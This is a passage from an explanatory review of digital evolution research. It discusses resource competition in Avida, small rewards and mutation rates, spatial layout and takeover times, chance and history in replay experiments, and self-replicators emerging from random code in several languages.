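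Suppose that 36 organisms per update perform AND and four perform OR, and that the two resources are worth the same per unit. Each OR performer gets 12.5 units and each AND performer gets 2.5, so the OR performers reproduce faster. As they become more common, they deplete their own resource while the other recovers. The advantage disappears when there are 20 of each, all getting about 4.2 units. If OR performers become more common than that, AND performers have the advantage. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. It favours whichever type is rarer, so both can persist.

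An organism that performed both operations could collect both resources, but it would spend time executing the extra instructions and would have more working code that mutations could damage. When many organisms already use a resource, the small share that remains may not make up for these disadvantages.

Limited resources also make runs harder to compare. Bryson and Ofria note that a program's fitness then depends heavily on the current state of the resources, and therefore on what the other organisms are doing. The same program may do well in one population and badly in another.

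### Diversity and the supply of resources

Cooper and Ofria described stable ecosystems in Avida in a 2002 conference paper. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) used the same kind of depletable reward to test how resource supply affects diversity. They provided nine resources, one for each logic operation, and varied the inflow across six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each rate. Each population had 3,000 organisms with genomes of 100 instructions. Newborns replaced organisms chosen at random, so there were no neighbourhoods to keep species apart. Because the organisms reproduce asexually, Chow and colleagues defined species as clusters of closely related organisms.

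Diversity was highest at intermediate resource inflows, although no run ended with more than six species. When resources were very scarce, performing the operations took more energy than the rewards provided, and the organisms lived on the same basic energy as their ancestor. When resources were very abundant, the fastest-reproducing species took over. At intermediate inflows, several species divided the resources in ways that differed from run to run.

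Chow and colleagues also tested whether these species were coexisting or only replacing each other slowly. They took a community of six species, turned off mutation and reintroduced one species at low numbers. That species increased until the community returned to a stable balance, as negative frequency-dependent selection predicts. In *Evolved digital ecosystems*, Olson, Adami and colleagues (2013) later followed Avida communities for thousands of generations and found no significant long-term loss of diversity.

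A single species took over in each of Chow and colleagues' richest environments, and also in Lenski and colleagues' closely studied run. The species that took over in Lenski and colleagues' run performed all nine operations. Those in Chow and colleagues' environments skipped the harder ones, because the resources for the simplest operations were enough to support the whole population. The experiments differed in several settings, including whether genomes could grow, so comparing them cannot establish why the results differed. The reward rule is a likely cause, since under Lenski and colleagues' rule each additional operation multiplied merit again.

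The drop in diversity at high inflows also depends on design choices. Under Bryson and Ofria's percentage rule, a tenfold increase in inflow gives every organism ten times as much, so the OR performers in the example above would still get five times as much as the AND performers. Resources can become effectively unlimited only if something caps what an organism can take or gain. The fixed population matters too. In nature, a richer environment may support more organisms, which use up some of the extra resources, but Chow and colleagues kept the population at 3,000, so the surplus could accumulate. Their results show that competition for several resources is enough to produce and maintain species, even without geography or predators, but the inflow at which diversity peaks depends much more on their settings.

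### Small rewards and frequent mutations

Avida's default rewards are very large by biological standards. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (2011), Chase Nelson and John Sanford reported that average fitness rose about 20-million-fold in 10,000 generations under the default settings. They compared this with laboratory populations of *E. coli*, whose growth rate rose about 48 per cent over the same number of generations. They therefore tested what would evolve with much smaller rewards.

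Sanford, a horticultural scientist at Cornell University and a critic of standard evolutionary theory, argues that harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them, a process he calls genetic entropy. The Avida results would support part of that argument if they applied beyond Avida, so the settings need careful checking.

Nelson and Sanford gave all nine operations the same reward and tried eight reward sizes, from no increase in fitness to a doubling, with 20 runs for each. They counted an operation as evolved if at least half the population performed it at the end of a run. No operations evolved when the reward was 7.5 per cent or less. When it was 25 per cent, an average of 5.8 evolved, compared with 8.6 under the default rewards.

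In a further set of runs, the operations evolved under the default rewards, which were then reduced. When the new reward was 7.5 per cent or less, the populations lost the operations. This is the strongest part of the study, because it shows that rare useful mutations and short runs cannot fully explain why the small rewards failed.

Nelson and Sanford concluded that chance, or random drift, overwhelms selection when fitness effects are small. But by the standard formula they cite, 1/(2N), drift in a population of 3,600 dominates only when fitness effects are below 0.014 per cent, less than 1/500 of 7.5 per cent. Drift is unlikely to explain the whole gap, even if the effective population was much smaller than 3,600.

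The mutation rate is a better explanation. Nelson and Sanford used Avida's default of 0.0075 errors per instruction copied, three times the rate in Lenski and colleagues' experiment. A simple calculation shows why this matters:

1. An operation raises fitness by a fraction s, and each copying has a probability u of breaking it.
2. For each working offspring of an organism without the operation, an organism with it leaves (1 + s)(1 − u) offspring that can still perform it. Mutations that damage the copying code affect both types equally, so they cancel out.
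3. Selection and mutation balance when the fraction of the population that performs the operation is 1 − u(1 + s)/s.
4. For this fraction to be at least half, s must be at least u ÷ (0.5 − u).

The table applies this formula at both mutation rates. It treats each operation separately and leaves out insertions, deletions and mutations that restore a broken operation.

| Instructions the operation needs | Reward needed at 0.0075 errors per instruction | Reward needed at 0.0025 errors per instruction |
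|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 17% | 5.2% |
| 28 (the median for EQU in Lenski and colleagues' runs) | 61% | 16% |

The simplest operations need one NAND instruction and a few others to handle input and output, so they could plausibly take five instructions in total. With five, the formula gives a minimum reward of 8 per cent, close to the level at which Nelson and Sanford found that selection stopped working. At the lower mutation rate, about a third of that reward would be enough. Their threshold therefore probably reflects the mutation rate and the requirement that half the population perform the operation more than any general limit on selection.

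They could have tested this by combining small rewards with a lower mutation rate. They reduced the rate to 0.004 errors per instruction but reported results only with the default rewards. The average frequency of the evolved operations then rose from 84.5 to 90 per cent, the direction the formula predicts. At that mutation rate, an operation that needs five instructions should reach half the population with a reward of about 4 per cent.

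The 2011 paper seems to have drawn no peer-reviewed reply. In a sequel, Nelson and Sanford (2013) compared Avida with Mendel's Accountant, a program associated with Sanford's work on genetic entropy, and attributed most of the discrepancies to different default settings. Critics discuss the sequel in *Avida and Genetic Entropy*, a thread on the Peaceful Science forum, but mainly dispute the claim that the human genome is decaying. One points out that much selection affects only how organisms do relative to each other, so a count of harmful mutations cannot show that a population is heading for extinction. A commenter in another thread, *Drs. Sanford and Carter respond to PS Scientists*, objects more directly that a simulation shows the model's selection threshold but nothing new about the real world. Nelson and Sanford had already written that the threshold would differ between biological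 and digital systems.

Their criticism of Avida's default rewards is still reasonable. By the formula above, a 16 per cent reward would keep EQU in half the population at Lenski and colleagues' mutation rate, but the default is 3,100 per cent. EQU might need more than 16 per cent to spread initially, because the mutation that produces it usually destroys another operation. To find out how much more, an experimenter would have to repeat Lenski and colleagues' runs with smaller rewards at the same mutation rate.

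## Spatial arrangement of the population

The layout of the population and the size of the reward both affect how fast a rewarded variant spreads. In digital evolution, a layout is mainly a rule for where offspring go. Because a newborn usually replaces another organism, this rule also determines which organisms compete.

### Where offspring go

In a well-mixed population, a newborn can replace any organism, so all organisms compete with each other. Chow et al. and Gupta et al. used this setup in Avida.

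On Avida's usual 60 × 60 grid, newborns land next to their parents, so organisms compete only with those nearby. Once a successful type has spread a little, most of its members are surrounded by relatives. Their offspring mostly replace those relatives, so the type expands only at the edge of its patch.

The designer also has to decide which organism each newborn replaces. In the first version of Avida, Adami and Brown had each newborn replace the oldest organism in its immediate neighbourhood. Chu (1999) described sanda, a successor to Avida in which a newborn can occupy its parent's cell or any of the eight around it. Users can define how the program chooses among these nine cells, and Chu warned that their choice of rule affects the dynamics.

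Tierra's organisms occupy a line of memory addresses. Parasitism is local because a parasite needs a host within its search limit. Competition for space is global, since a single reaper queue covers the whole memory and a birth at one end can cause a death at the other.

Avida can also divide its organisms into separate groups, or demes. *Harnessing Avida for Systems and Software Engineering*, a guide from DevoLab, the laboratory that develops Avida, explains that an experimenter can copy a whole deme when it meets some condition, such as reaching a certain age, or make demes compete on a score the experimenter defines. Some offspring can migrate from one deme to another.

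### How long a takeover takes

Suppose one organism in a population of 3,600 is so superior that no other type can displace its descendants, and that each of them has one offspring per generation. In a well-mixed population, their number can double every generation, so the takeover needs about 12 generations (2¹² = 4,096).

On the grid, the type can advance by at most one cell per generation in each direction. After t generations, it occupies at most a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells, so it needs at least 30 generations to cover the whole grid. Its proportional growth slows because only organisms at the border contribute to it. After 15 generations the square contains 961 organisms, and the next generation adds 128, or 13 per cent, whereas in a well-mixed population the type would double.

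| Organisms | Grid | Generations, well-mixed | Generations, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 × 20 | 9 | 10 |
| 3,600 | 60 × 60 | 12 | 30 |
| 40,000 | 200 × 200 | 16 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 × 1,000 | 20 | 500 |

The well-mixed time grows with the logarithm of the population size N, while the grid time grows as √N ÷ 2. Quadrupling the population adds two generations to the well-mixed time and doubles the grid time.

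These figures are minimums, because they assume that offspring never replace relatives. In a well-mixed population of 3,600 with random placement of offspring, replacing the last few inferior organisms adds about eight generations. On the grid, an organism on a straight border has only three of its eight neighboring cells across the border, so the border advances by less than one cell per generation on average. A smaller advantage would slow the takeover in both layouts.

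Slower spread gives older types more time to improve, as Adami and Brown argued. We can measure this extra time by adding up the older organisms alive in each generation of the takeover. In the idealized population of 3,600, the total is about 39,000 when the population is well mixed and 72,000 on the grid. If the older types keep reproducing at their usual rate, they have nearly twice as many chances to produce an improvement on the grid as in the well-mixed population. In a population of a million, they have about 18 times as many.

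Adami and Brown had seen large Tierra soups become uniform and then stall, and they found that this happened less in Avida. But their Avida populations were small. On the 40 × 40 grid where they measured the ages of genotypes, a genotype needs at least 11 generations to take over if offspring can be placed anywhere, and at least 20 if they are placed next to their parents. The gap is wider on the larger grids used in later experiments.

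Slow takeovers also make diversity harder to interpret. On a large grid, two types may both persist for hundreds of generations only because the better one has not yet reached the other side, so counting the types at one moment cannot distinguish lasting coexistence from an unfinished takeover. Chow and colleagues ruled out an unfinished takeover in their well-mixed populations by reintroducing a species at low numbers.

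### Uneven resources

A grid also lets the experimenter put different rewards in different places. In *Spatial resource heterogeneity increases diversity and evolutionary potential* (2017), Dolson, Pérez and colleagues placed circular patches of resources on Avida's grid. Each patch rewarded one logic operation, and where patches overlapped, an organism could gain from performing several.

The first experiments used two patches, one for NOT and one for OR-NOT, each with a radius of 14 cells. When the patches partly overlapped, three types of organism coexisted, one in each patch and a third, which performed both operations, in the overlap. When the patches did not touch, no type performed both. Organisms that performed both were present at the end of more than half the runs only when the overlap contained at least about 50 cells.

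Dolson and colleagues then made more complicated environments by changing the size of the patches, changing the distance between them, or choosing their number, size and position at random. They used the Shannon index to measure both unevenness, based on the combinations of resources in the cells, and diversity, based on the combinations of resources that organisms could use. Diversity rose with unevenness in all three sets of experiments. In the random environments, each additional unit of unevenness was associated with about a third of a unit more diversity, although unevenness explained only 28 per cent of the variation in diversity.

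All three methods gave the same result, so it is unlikely to come from one particular arrangement of patches. However, it does depend on two other choices by Dolson and colleagues, who made the patches large enough to support stable populations and let organisms survive anywhere on the grid. Some other studies have found that diversity peaks at intermediate unevenness, which could happen if finer divisions leave species with too little habitat to survive. The placement rule probably matters too, because if offspring could land anywhere, most offspring of a specialist would land outside its patch.

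The same experiments tested whether diversity helps complex features evolve. EQU earned a reward everywhere, and more diverse populations were more likely to evolve it, but the average number of resources per cell had a much larger effect. That fits Lenski and colleagues' finding that simpler rewarded operations supply the parts for EQU. A researcher who changed the patches and saw EQU evolve more often could easily attribute this to the spatial pattern, when the main cause was that more cells rewarded the simpler operations.

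In *Spatial resource heterogeneity creates local hotspots of evolutionary potential*, Dolson and Ofria (2017) asked where on the grid new abilities first appear. They did 100 runs in each of eight of the random environments, and another 100 with every resource available everywhere. For each of the nine logic operations, they recorded the cell of the first organism to perform it. Selection for an ability cannot affect where it first appears, because no organism has yet earned the reward.

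There were 81 maps, nine for each environment and nine for the uniform control. On 43 of them, the first appearances were clustered more than chance would explain, and 40 of these had at least one identifiable hotspot. None of the control maps showed significant clustering, so the grid alone did not create the hotspots.

The causes of the hotspots are still unclear. Within a single environment, the resources in a cell sometimes predicted very well where an operation would appear. But a resource associated with more first appearances in one environment could be associated with fewer in another, and models fitted across environments explained only 3 to 13 per cent of the variation. Local diversity did not explain the hotspots either. For the five most complex operations, the 5 × 5 block of cells around a hotspot was no more diverse than blocks elsewhere.

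Dolson and Ofria thought the most promising explanation for the hotspots was the route a lineage takes across the grid, because the route affects what rewards the lineage meets and in what order. They had not tested this statistically. Every run started with one organism in the upper left corner, and in three environments the lineages that first evolved EQU rarely passed through the lower right corner. The ancestor's starting position may therefore have helped determine where the hotspots were.

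### Marks on family trees

Biologists often have only a family tree from which to work out how a population evolved. Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, tested whether layout leaves a recognizable mark on such trees, and whether the mark is the same in different simulations. They used three systems:

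- A simple model had 32,768 organisms, each with a single number as its genome, which was also its fitness. The population was either well-mixed or divided among 1,024 islands in a ring, with 1 per cent of organisms moving to a neighbouring island each generation.
- Avida had 3,600 organisms, either well-mixed or on a wrapped grid.
- Gen3sis simulates species spreading over a map, in this case South America over 30 million years. Moreno and colleagues added 30 rivers and made water either no barrier or 50 times harder to cross than land.

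The ring restricts the spread of a superior type much more than Avida's grid does. Each island has 32 organisms, so about one migrant leaves it every three generations. Even if a superior type spread by one island per generation in both directions, it would need 512 generations to reach every island, compared with about 15 to take over a well-mixed population of the same total size.

The table shows how spatial structure changed four measures of the tree. Distinctiveness is higher when organisms share less ancestry, and imbalance is higher when some branches have many more descendants than others.

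| Measure | Simple model | Avida | Gen3sis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance between pairs | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Average distinctiveness | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Average distance between pairs | Lower | No significant change | Higher |
| Imbalance | Lower | No significant change | Higher |

(When the number of organisms is fixed, the total and the average of the same distances should rise or fall together. The paper describes both in terms of nodes on the tree, but the software must calculate them differently.)

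Only the total distance changed in the same direction in all three systems. Distinctiveness also changed in the same direction in the simple model and Avida, which is useful evidence because their organisms reproduce in very different ways. Gen3sis may have differed because the number of species kept growing, or because its trees connect species instead of individuals. Results from Avida give some support to the second explanation. When Moreno and colleagues drew Avida's trees with genotypes instead of individual organisms, several effects changed direction, many of them effects of spatial structure. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same runs if they recorded ancestry differently.

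A layout cannot be identified even from the consistent signs of spatial structure, because weaker selection also raised total distance and distinctiveness in both the simple model and Avida. In Avida, Moreno and colleagues weakened selection by raising from 20 to 50 per cent the chance that an organism dies when it reproduces, a change unrelated to spatial layout.

Layout could also hide the effects of other design variables. In a well-mixed Avida population, giving each of four operations its own limited resource clearly changed the phylogenetic tree. On the grid, the four-resource treatment had no significant effect, and only a treatment with 28 resources had one.

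### Layouts that change the odds

Layout can also affect whether a useful mutation takes over at all. Most new mutations, even beneficial ones, disappear by chance while they are still rare. *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, 2005) studies the effect of layout by representing a population as a network. Each point is an individual, and the links show where its offspring can go.

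In a well-mixed population of N individuals, a single mutant that reproduces r times as fast as the others takes over with probability (1 − 1/r) ÷ (1 − 1/rᴺ). This is about 9 per cent for a mutant with a 10 per cent advantage in a population of 3,600. According to EvoLudo's *Moran graphs*, part of an online guide to evolutionary dynamics, the probability is the same on a regular lattice. Avida's grid is a regular lattice because its edges join, giving every cell eight neighbours. In this model, a wrapped grid therefore slows takeovers without making them less likely.

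Other layouts do change the probability. In a star, one central individual is linked to all the others, which are linked only to it. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory* replaces r with r² in the formula for a large star, so a mutant with a 10 per cent advantage takes over about 17 per cent of the time. A mutant at the edge has to place an offspring in the centre, and that offspring then has to reproduce before another individual replaces it. Faster reproduction helps at both steps. Layouts that amplify selection, as the star does, make beneficial mutations more likely to take over and harmful ones less likely. Stronger amplification also makes takeovers slower. Other layouts suppress selection and leave more to chance.

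The star's effect depends on the order of birth and death. The formula applies when an individual reproduces first, with faster types more likely to do so, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. If a random individual dies first and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, the same star suppresses selection. When an individual at the edge dies, its only neighbour is the centre, which fills the gap however unfit it is. Fitness matters only when the centre dies, which is rare in a large population. Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics*, found the same reversal in most of the random networks they studied.

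Avida is closer to the birth-first model because an organism finishes copying itself before its offspring overwrites a neighbour. The match is not exact if the offspring always replaces the oldest neighbour instead of a random one.

The order of birth and death matters even more for cooperation. Lieberman and colleagues showed that the outcome of a game between strategies can depend entirely on the network. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) compared several update rules for a game in which cooperators pay a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit b. When death comes first, weak selection in a large population favours cooperation if b/c is greater than the number of neighbours. With eight neighbours, the benefit has to be more than eight times the cost. When birth comes first, no benefit is large enough, because cooperators help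 the neighbours whose offspring may replace them.

Digital organisms can interact in ways that this game leaves out. For example, Tierra's group-living organisms needed a similar organism just before them in memory, so they could succeed only where relatives were often next to each other. Still, if cooperation fails to evolve on Avida's default grid, the rule for filling cells may be the reason. The same organisms might cooperate if an organism died first and its neighbours then competed for the empty cell.

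## Chance and history in repeated runs

Replicate runs can end differently even when an experimenter keeps every design variable the same. EQU, for example, evolved in fewer than half of Lenski and colleagues' fully rewarded populations. In his book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life on Earth to an early point, such as the Cambrian explosion about 540 million years ago, and letting it run again. He argued that the living world would probably turn out very different, but thought that nobody could do the experiment.

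Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale. In 1995, Travisano and colleagues published such an experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*. They took 12 populations that had evolved separately from the same ancestor for 2,000 generations on the sugar glucose. They started three new populations from each one, and these 36 evolved for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

### Dividing an outcome into three parts

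This design lets researchers divide a trait's evolution in the new environment into three parts. Adaptation is the change in the trait's average from the founders to their descendants. History is the variation between populations with different founders. Chance is the variation between replicates with the same founder.

The table gives an invented example with three founders and three replicates of each. The trait is fitness on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten.

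| Founder | Founder's fitness | Fitness of its three replicates at the end | Average of replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |

1. The founders average 3 and their descendants average 6, so adaptation is 3.
2. Within each group of replicates the variance is 1. Chance is its square root, which is also 1.
3. The group averages are 4, 6 and 8, which have a variance of 4. Part of this is chance, because three replicates of one founder would not average exactly the same as three more. Averaging over three replicates leaves a third of the chance variance, so history accounts for 4 − 1/3, or about 3.7. The square root is 1.9.

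The founders' standard deviation was 2, so almost all the differences between them remained. If each founder's replicates had ended at 5, 6 and 7, the effects of adaptation and chance would be unchanged, but the effect of history would be zero.

Travisano and colleagues found that evolution on maltose largely erased the fitness differences that had built up on glucose. Chance and history mattered more for cell size, which was not under direct selection.

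The term "adaptation" can be misleading, because the calculation counts any shift that the populations share, whatever caused it. If a mutation operator inserted more instructions than it deleted, genomes might grow in every population even if selection did not favor longer ones, and the growth would count as adaptation.

### The footprint of history in Avida

In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) separated these three influences in Avida. Organisms that had evolved in one environment adapted quickly to another, although their history still affected their fitness. Adaptation mattered most when the two environments were dissimilar, and history mattered more when they were similar.

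Travisano and colleagues had suggested that a long enough past might have effects that even strong selection could not erase. In *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021) tested this by varying the length of the past. They evolved ten Avida populations from one ancestor for 500,000 updates, or about 66,000 generations, in an environment that rewarded 38 logic operations. They saved the most common genotype in each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates. Each of these 30 genotypes then founded ten populations in each of two new environments, and the resulting 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates.

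Of the two new environments, Overlapping rewarded the original 38 operations and 38 more, while Orthogonal rewarded only the 38 new ones. Bundy and colleagues split the operations as Wagenaar and Adami had done, so that both halves were about equally difficult.

| Trait and new environment | After a short past (20,000 updates) | After a long past (500,000 updates) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness, Overlapping | Adaptation largest, several times the size of history; chance in between | History as large as adaptation, or slightly larger |
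| Fitness, Orthogonal | Adaptation largest, then chance, then history | Adaptation still larger than history |
| Genome length, both | Chance and history about equal; no significant adaptation | History larger than chance; adaptation small or not significant |

A longer evolutionary past reduced the contribution of adaptation in the Overlapping environment but hardly changed it in the Orthogonal one. In all ten lineages, a long past reduced the gain in fitness by a larger factor in the Overlapping environment. This would happen about once in 500 times if the environments did not differ.

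Bundy and colleagues describe the deep footprint in the Overlapping environment as a constraint on adaptation. But founders with a long history may simply have had less left to gain there, because they had already evolved many of the operations it still rewarded. Gains did not also fall in the Orthogonal environment, where they should have fallen if a long history had made genomes harder to change.

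How much history contributes also depends on the reward list. Rewards in this experiment multiplied each other, so a founder that could perform a few more of the original operations started with much higher fitness in the Overlapping environment. With smaller rewards, the same founders would have started with more similar fitness.

The results for fitness and genome length differ because selection acts on them differently. Selection greatly increased fitness in every population. It barely affected genome length, which tended to drift but stay near the length each population inherited. Seven of the ten original populations ended with slightly longer genomes than the ancestor and three with shorter ones.

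Whether selection affects genome length is a design choice. With a constant base merit, for example, genomes would probably shrink in most populations, and much of that change would count as adaptation. The estimated contributions of adaptation, history and chance to a trait therefore depend on the settings and may differ on another platform.

### Finding the mutations that mattered

The three-part division shows how much the past mattered, but not which past events did. To identify those events, researchers restart a population from saved points in its past and count how often the outcome recurs. Blount and colleagues did this in 2008, after one *E. coli* population unexpectedly evolved the ability to use citrate. Restarts from early samples never evolved the ability, but some restarts from later samples did, so something that happened in between had made the ability more likely to evolve.

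Yedid, Ofria and Lenski (2008) used replays in Avida to study whether a complex feature, the operation EQU, evolved again after disappearing in a mass extinction. Both chance and the survivors' history affected whether it did. Lineages that regained EQU often reused much of their ancestors' code for it, although the amount varied greatly.

Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, looked for the individual mutations that made associative learning more likely to evolve. Their organisms followed a path by responding to numbers that stood for "left" and "right". The numbers differed for each organism, so it could not inherit their meanings and had to learn them during its life. Only 16 of 200 populations (8 per cent) had evolved and kept this ability by the end.

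Ferguson and Ofria then traced four successful lineages and started 50 replays from every 50th step, up to step 1,000. They also ran replays from every step in the stretch where the chance of learning rose most. In one lineage, learning evolved in 20 per cent of replays from step 400, 44 per cent from step 450 and 84 per cent from step 500. The original lineage did not start learning until step 537. By then the outcome was likely, so the mutation that completed the ability was only part of the explanation.

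A rise from 20 to 84 per cent is far too large to be sampling error, but jumps at single steps are less certain. Ferguson and Ofria defined a potentiating mutation as a step that raised the share by at least 25 percentage points. With 50 replays per step, the difference between two steps has a standard error of up to 10 points. They examined about 300 steps in detail, so chance could produce up to about two jumps of that size. More replays at those steps would show which jumps were real.

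The lineages may also be unrepresentative. Replays take a lot of computation, so Ferguson and Ofria chose three of the lineages because they reached stable learning in the fewest steps. Lineages that took more steps may have relied on other kinds of mutation.

Important mutations are hard to recognize as they happen because they don't always improve fitness. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) replayed a population of programs evolving to solve a predefined problem. The chance of eventual success sometimes rose without a corresponding rise in fitness. They recommend saving the whole population at each point where possible, because restarting from a sample can bias the results. Ferguson and Ofria restarted from single organisms, so their replays measure a genotype's potential without the rest of its original population.

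Replays are most useful for rare outcomes. Ferguson and Lalejini give the example of 50 populations that start from the same point and all solve a problem. Replaying any of them would reveal little, because success was already likely at the start. The explanation must be something the populations all shared from the beginning.

### What every replicate shares

Populations in a typical Avida experiment start with the same ancestor, settings and substrate. The effects of these shared features are not counted as history or chance, which measure only differences between populations. A trait may recur because selection favours it under many conditions or because the platform leaves few alternatives, and both produce the same high repeatability.

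*Robust monomer-distribution biosignatures in evolving digital biota* (2011) describes Avida experiments with 28 instructions and four mutation treatments, which differed in how often mutations supplied each instruction. In every treatment, evolved genomes were rich in the instructions for input, output and NAND. This result is robust within Avida because the environment rewarded 73 logic tasks, each needing between one and five NANDs. If NOR had been the language's only logic operation, organisms could have performed the same tasks with it, and the abundance of NAND would have disappeared.

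The shared ancestor can also matter. In *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), researchers evolved populations from 914 different self-copying Avida programs, each eight instructions long. Only one of the two main classes of program evolved any computational traits. An experimenter who had started every run with a program from the other class would have consistently found that such traits do not evolve.

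Evidence from biology suggests that changing the platform could matter more than changing the founder. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) reviewed experiments and comparisons of living species in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, and found that related lineages often evolve similar solutions, but are less likely to do so as their starting points diverge. Bundy and colleagues' founders had evolved apart for up to 66,000 generations, but they all used the same 26 instructions on the same simulated processor. Programs on two different platforms may start further apart, because they may not share even an instruction set or a processor.

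### Adding the platform to the design

The obvious remedy is to treat the platform as a fourth source of variation by repeating the experiment on several platforms, with several founders on each and several replicates of each founder. Researchers could then estimate the variation between platforms the same way they estimate the variation between founders.

Suppose the trait is the number of logic operations an organism performs, out of nine. On platform A, half the populations end with seven and half with eight. On platform B, half end with two and half with three. Researchers using either platform alone would report a repeatable outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two platform averages, 7.5 and 2.5, have a standard deviation of 3.5, so nearly all the variation comes from the platform. If platform B had also averaged 7.5, the repeatability on A would be much less likely to come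 from a constraint specific to A.

Researchers can compare a trait across platforms only if it means the same thing on each one. Fitness doesn't meet this condition because it depends on how each platform allocates processor time, and Ray's comparison of four instruction sets showed that genome length is little better. Counts of logic operations are comparable only if every platform offers input, output and similar rewards. Researchers could also compare the direction of an effect, such as whether a longer evolutionary history reduces later gains when the old rewards continue.

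A program that evolved in Tierra cannot run in Avida, so each platform needs its own founders, and a difference between platforms could partly reflect their hand-written ancestors. Using several ancestors per platform would help to separate the effect of the platform from that of the ancestor. Biologists can sometimes go further by putting the same mutations into different strains. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, researchers put each of three beneficial mutations into four natural strains of *E. coli* and evolved the resulting bacteria in four environments. This let them separate the effect of the mutation from that of the strain.

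Something similar is possible with closely related instruction sets. An organism from Avida's default language should run unchanged in any of Bryson's deliberately poor languages, because those languages only add instructions to the default set. Researchers could place the same founders in each language and see whether they evolve differently.

Computing time would not be the main obstacle to repeating Bundy and colleagues' experiment on other platforms. The experiment took 5 million updates for the first phase and 60 million for the second, or about seven trillion executed instructions with full populations of 3,600 organisms. Repeating it on ten platforms of similar speed would take the equivalent of 650 million updates, fewer than the 3.5 billion in Bryson and Ofria's 35,000 runs of 100,000 updates each.

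Obtaining enough platforms is the hardest part, because extra replicates cannot make up for having too few. Even with unlimited replicates, the estimate of variation between platforms would remain uncertain. The table shows how uncertain, assuming platform averages follow a normal distribution.

| Platforms | 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
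|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

A second platform can show that a result is not unique to the first, but two platforms provide almost no basis for estimating how much results vary across platforms in general. Ten platforms would give a usable estimate, about as precise as an estimate of the effect of history from ten founders. However, someone would have to write or adapt each simulator, build a working ancestor for it and check that its rewards were comparable to those on the other platforms.

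The calculation also assumes that the platforms are a random sample of possible ones, which no existing collection is. Researchers could easily make ten versions of Avida by changing its instruction set, but the resulting narrow interval would apply only to machines like Avida. Comparing the ten versions would again not reveal the effects of anything they all had in common.

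## Self-replicators arising from random code in several languages

Tierra and Avida start from a human-written ancestor, so neither shows whether replication can arise without one. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started from random bytes and repeated the experiment in several programming languages. These languages differ much more than the four instruction sets Ray compared in Tierra, so the results come closer to a comparison across platforms.

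### A soup without an ancestor

The usual soup holds 131,072 programs, each 64 random bytes long. In each round, or epoch, the simulator does the following:

1. It pairs programs at random and joins each pair into one tape of 128 bytes.
2. It executes the tape from the first byte. Code and data share the tape, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. Execution stops when the program ends or the processor has read 8,192 characters.
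3. It splits the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup.

The number of programs never changes, and there is no fitness function. But a program that copies itself over its partner leaves two copies where there was one, so it can spread.

Most of the experiments used BFF, an extension of a deliberately minimal language called Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. They move two heads along the tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and mark the start and end of a loop. One replicator that arose in the soup was a short loop that copied a byte, moved both heads and jumped back. Its heads moved in opposite directions, so it wrote its copy backwards, but the copy matched the original because the code was a palindrome.

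Agüera y Arcas and colleagues looked for replicators indirectly. They measured how varied the individual bytes in the soup were, in bits per byte, and subtracted the soup's compressed size, also in bits per byte. Random bytes are varied but do not compress, so they score about zero. If copies of one program fill the soup, its bytes still vary, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the score is high. The method therefore detects when replicators have taken over the soup rather than when the first one appears.

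Self-replicators took over 40 per cent of 1,000 BFF runs within 16,000 epochs. To find out where they came from, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared four kinds of run, with 1,000 runs of each.

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairing | 16,000 | About 50% |

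Replicators took over in three of 1,000 short runs. If a replicator has a 22 per cent chance of taking over within 128 epochs, then probably at most about 1.4 per cent of the starting soups contained one. Mutation was not necessary either, since takeovers were at least as common without it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

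### Results by language

They also tried a single tape of 65,536 bytes with no separate programs, on which the processor starts at a random position and executes whatever it finds. The table includes two versions of Forth, a language whose instructions work on a stack, and the machine code of two commercial processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080.

| Language | Arrangement | Result from a random start |
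|---|---|---|
| BFF | Pairs of 64-byte programs | Takeover in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs |
| Forth, first version | Pairs of 64-byte programs | Takeover in almost all of 1,000 runs within 1,000 epochs |
| Forth, first version | Single tape | No replicators |
| Forth, second version | Single tape | Replicators after about 180 billion executed instructions |
| Z80 | Pairs of 16-byte programs on a grid | Several successive kinds of replicator |
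| 8080 | Single tape | Replicators made of two bytes repeated |
| SUBLEQ | Pairs of programs | No replicators |

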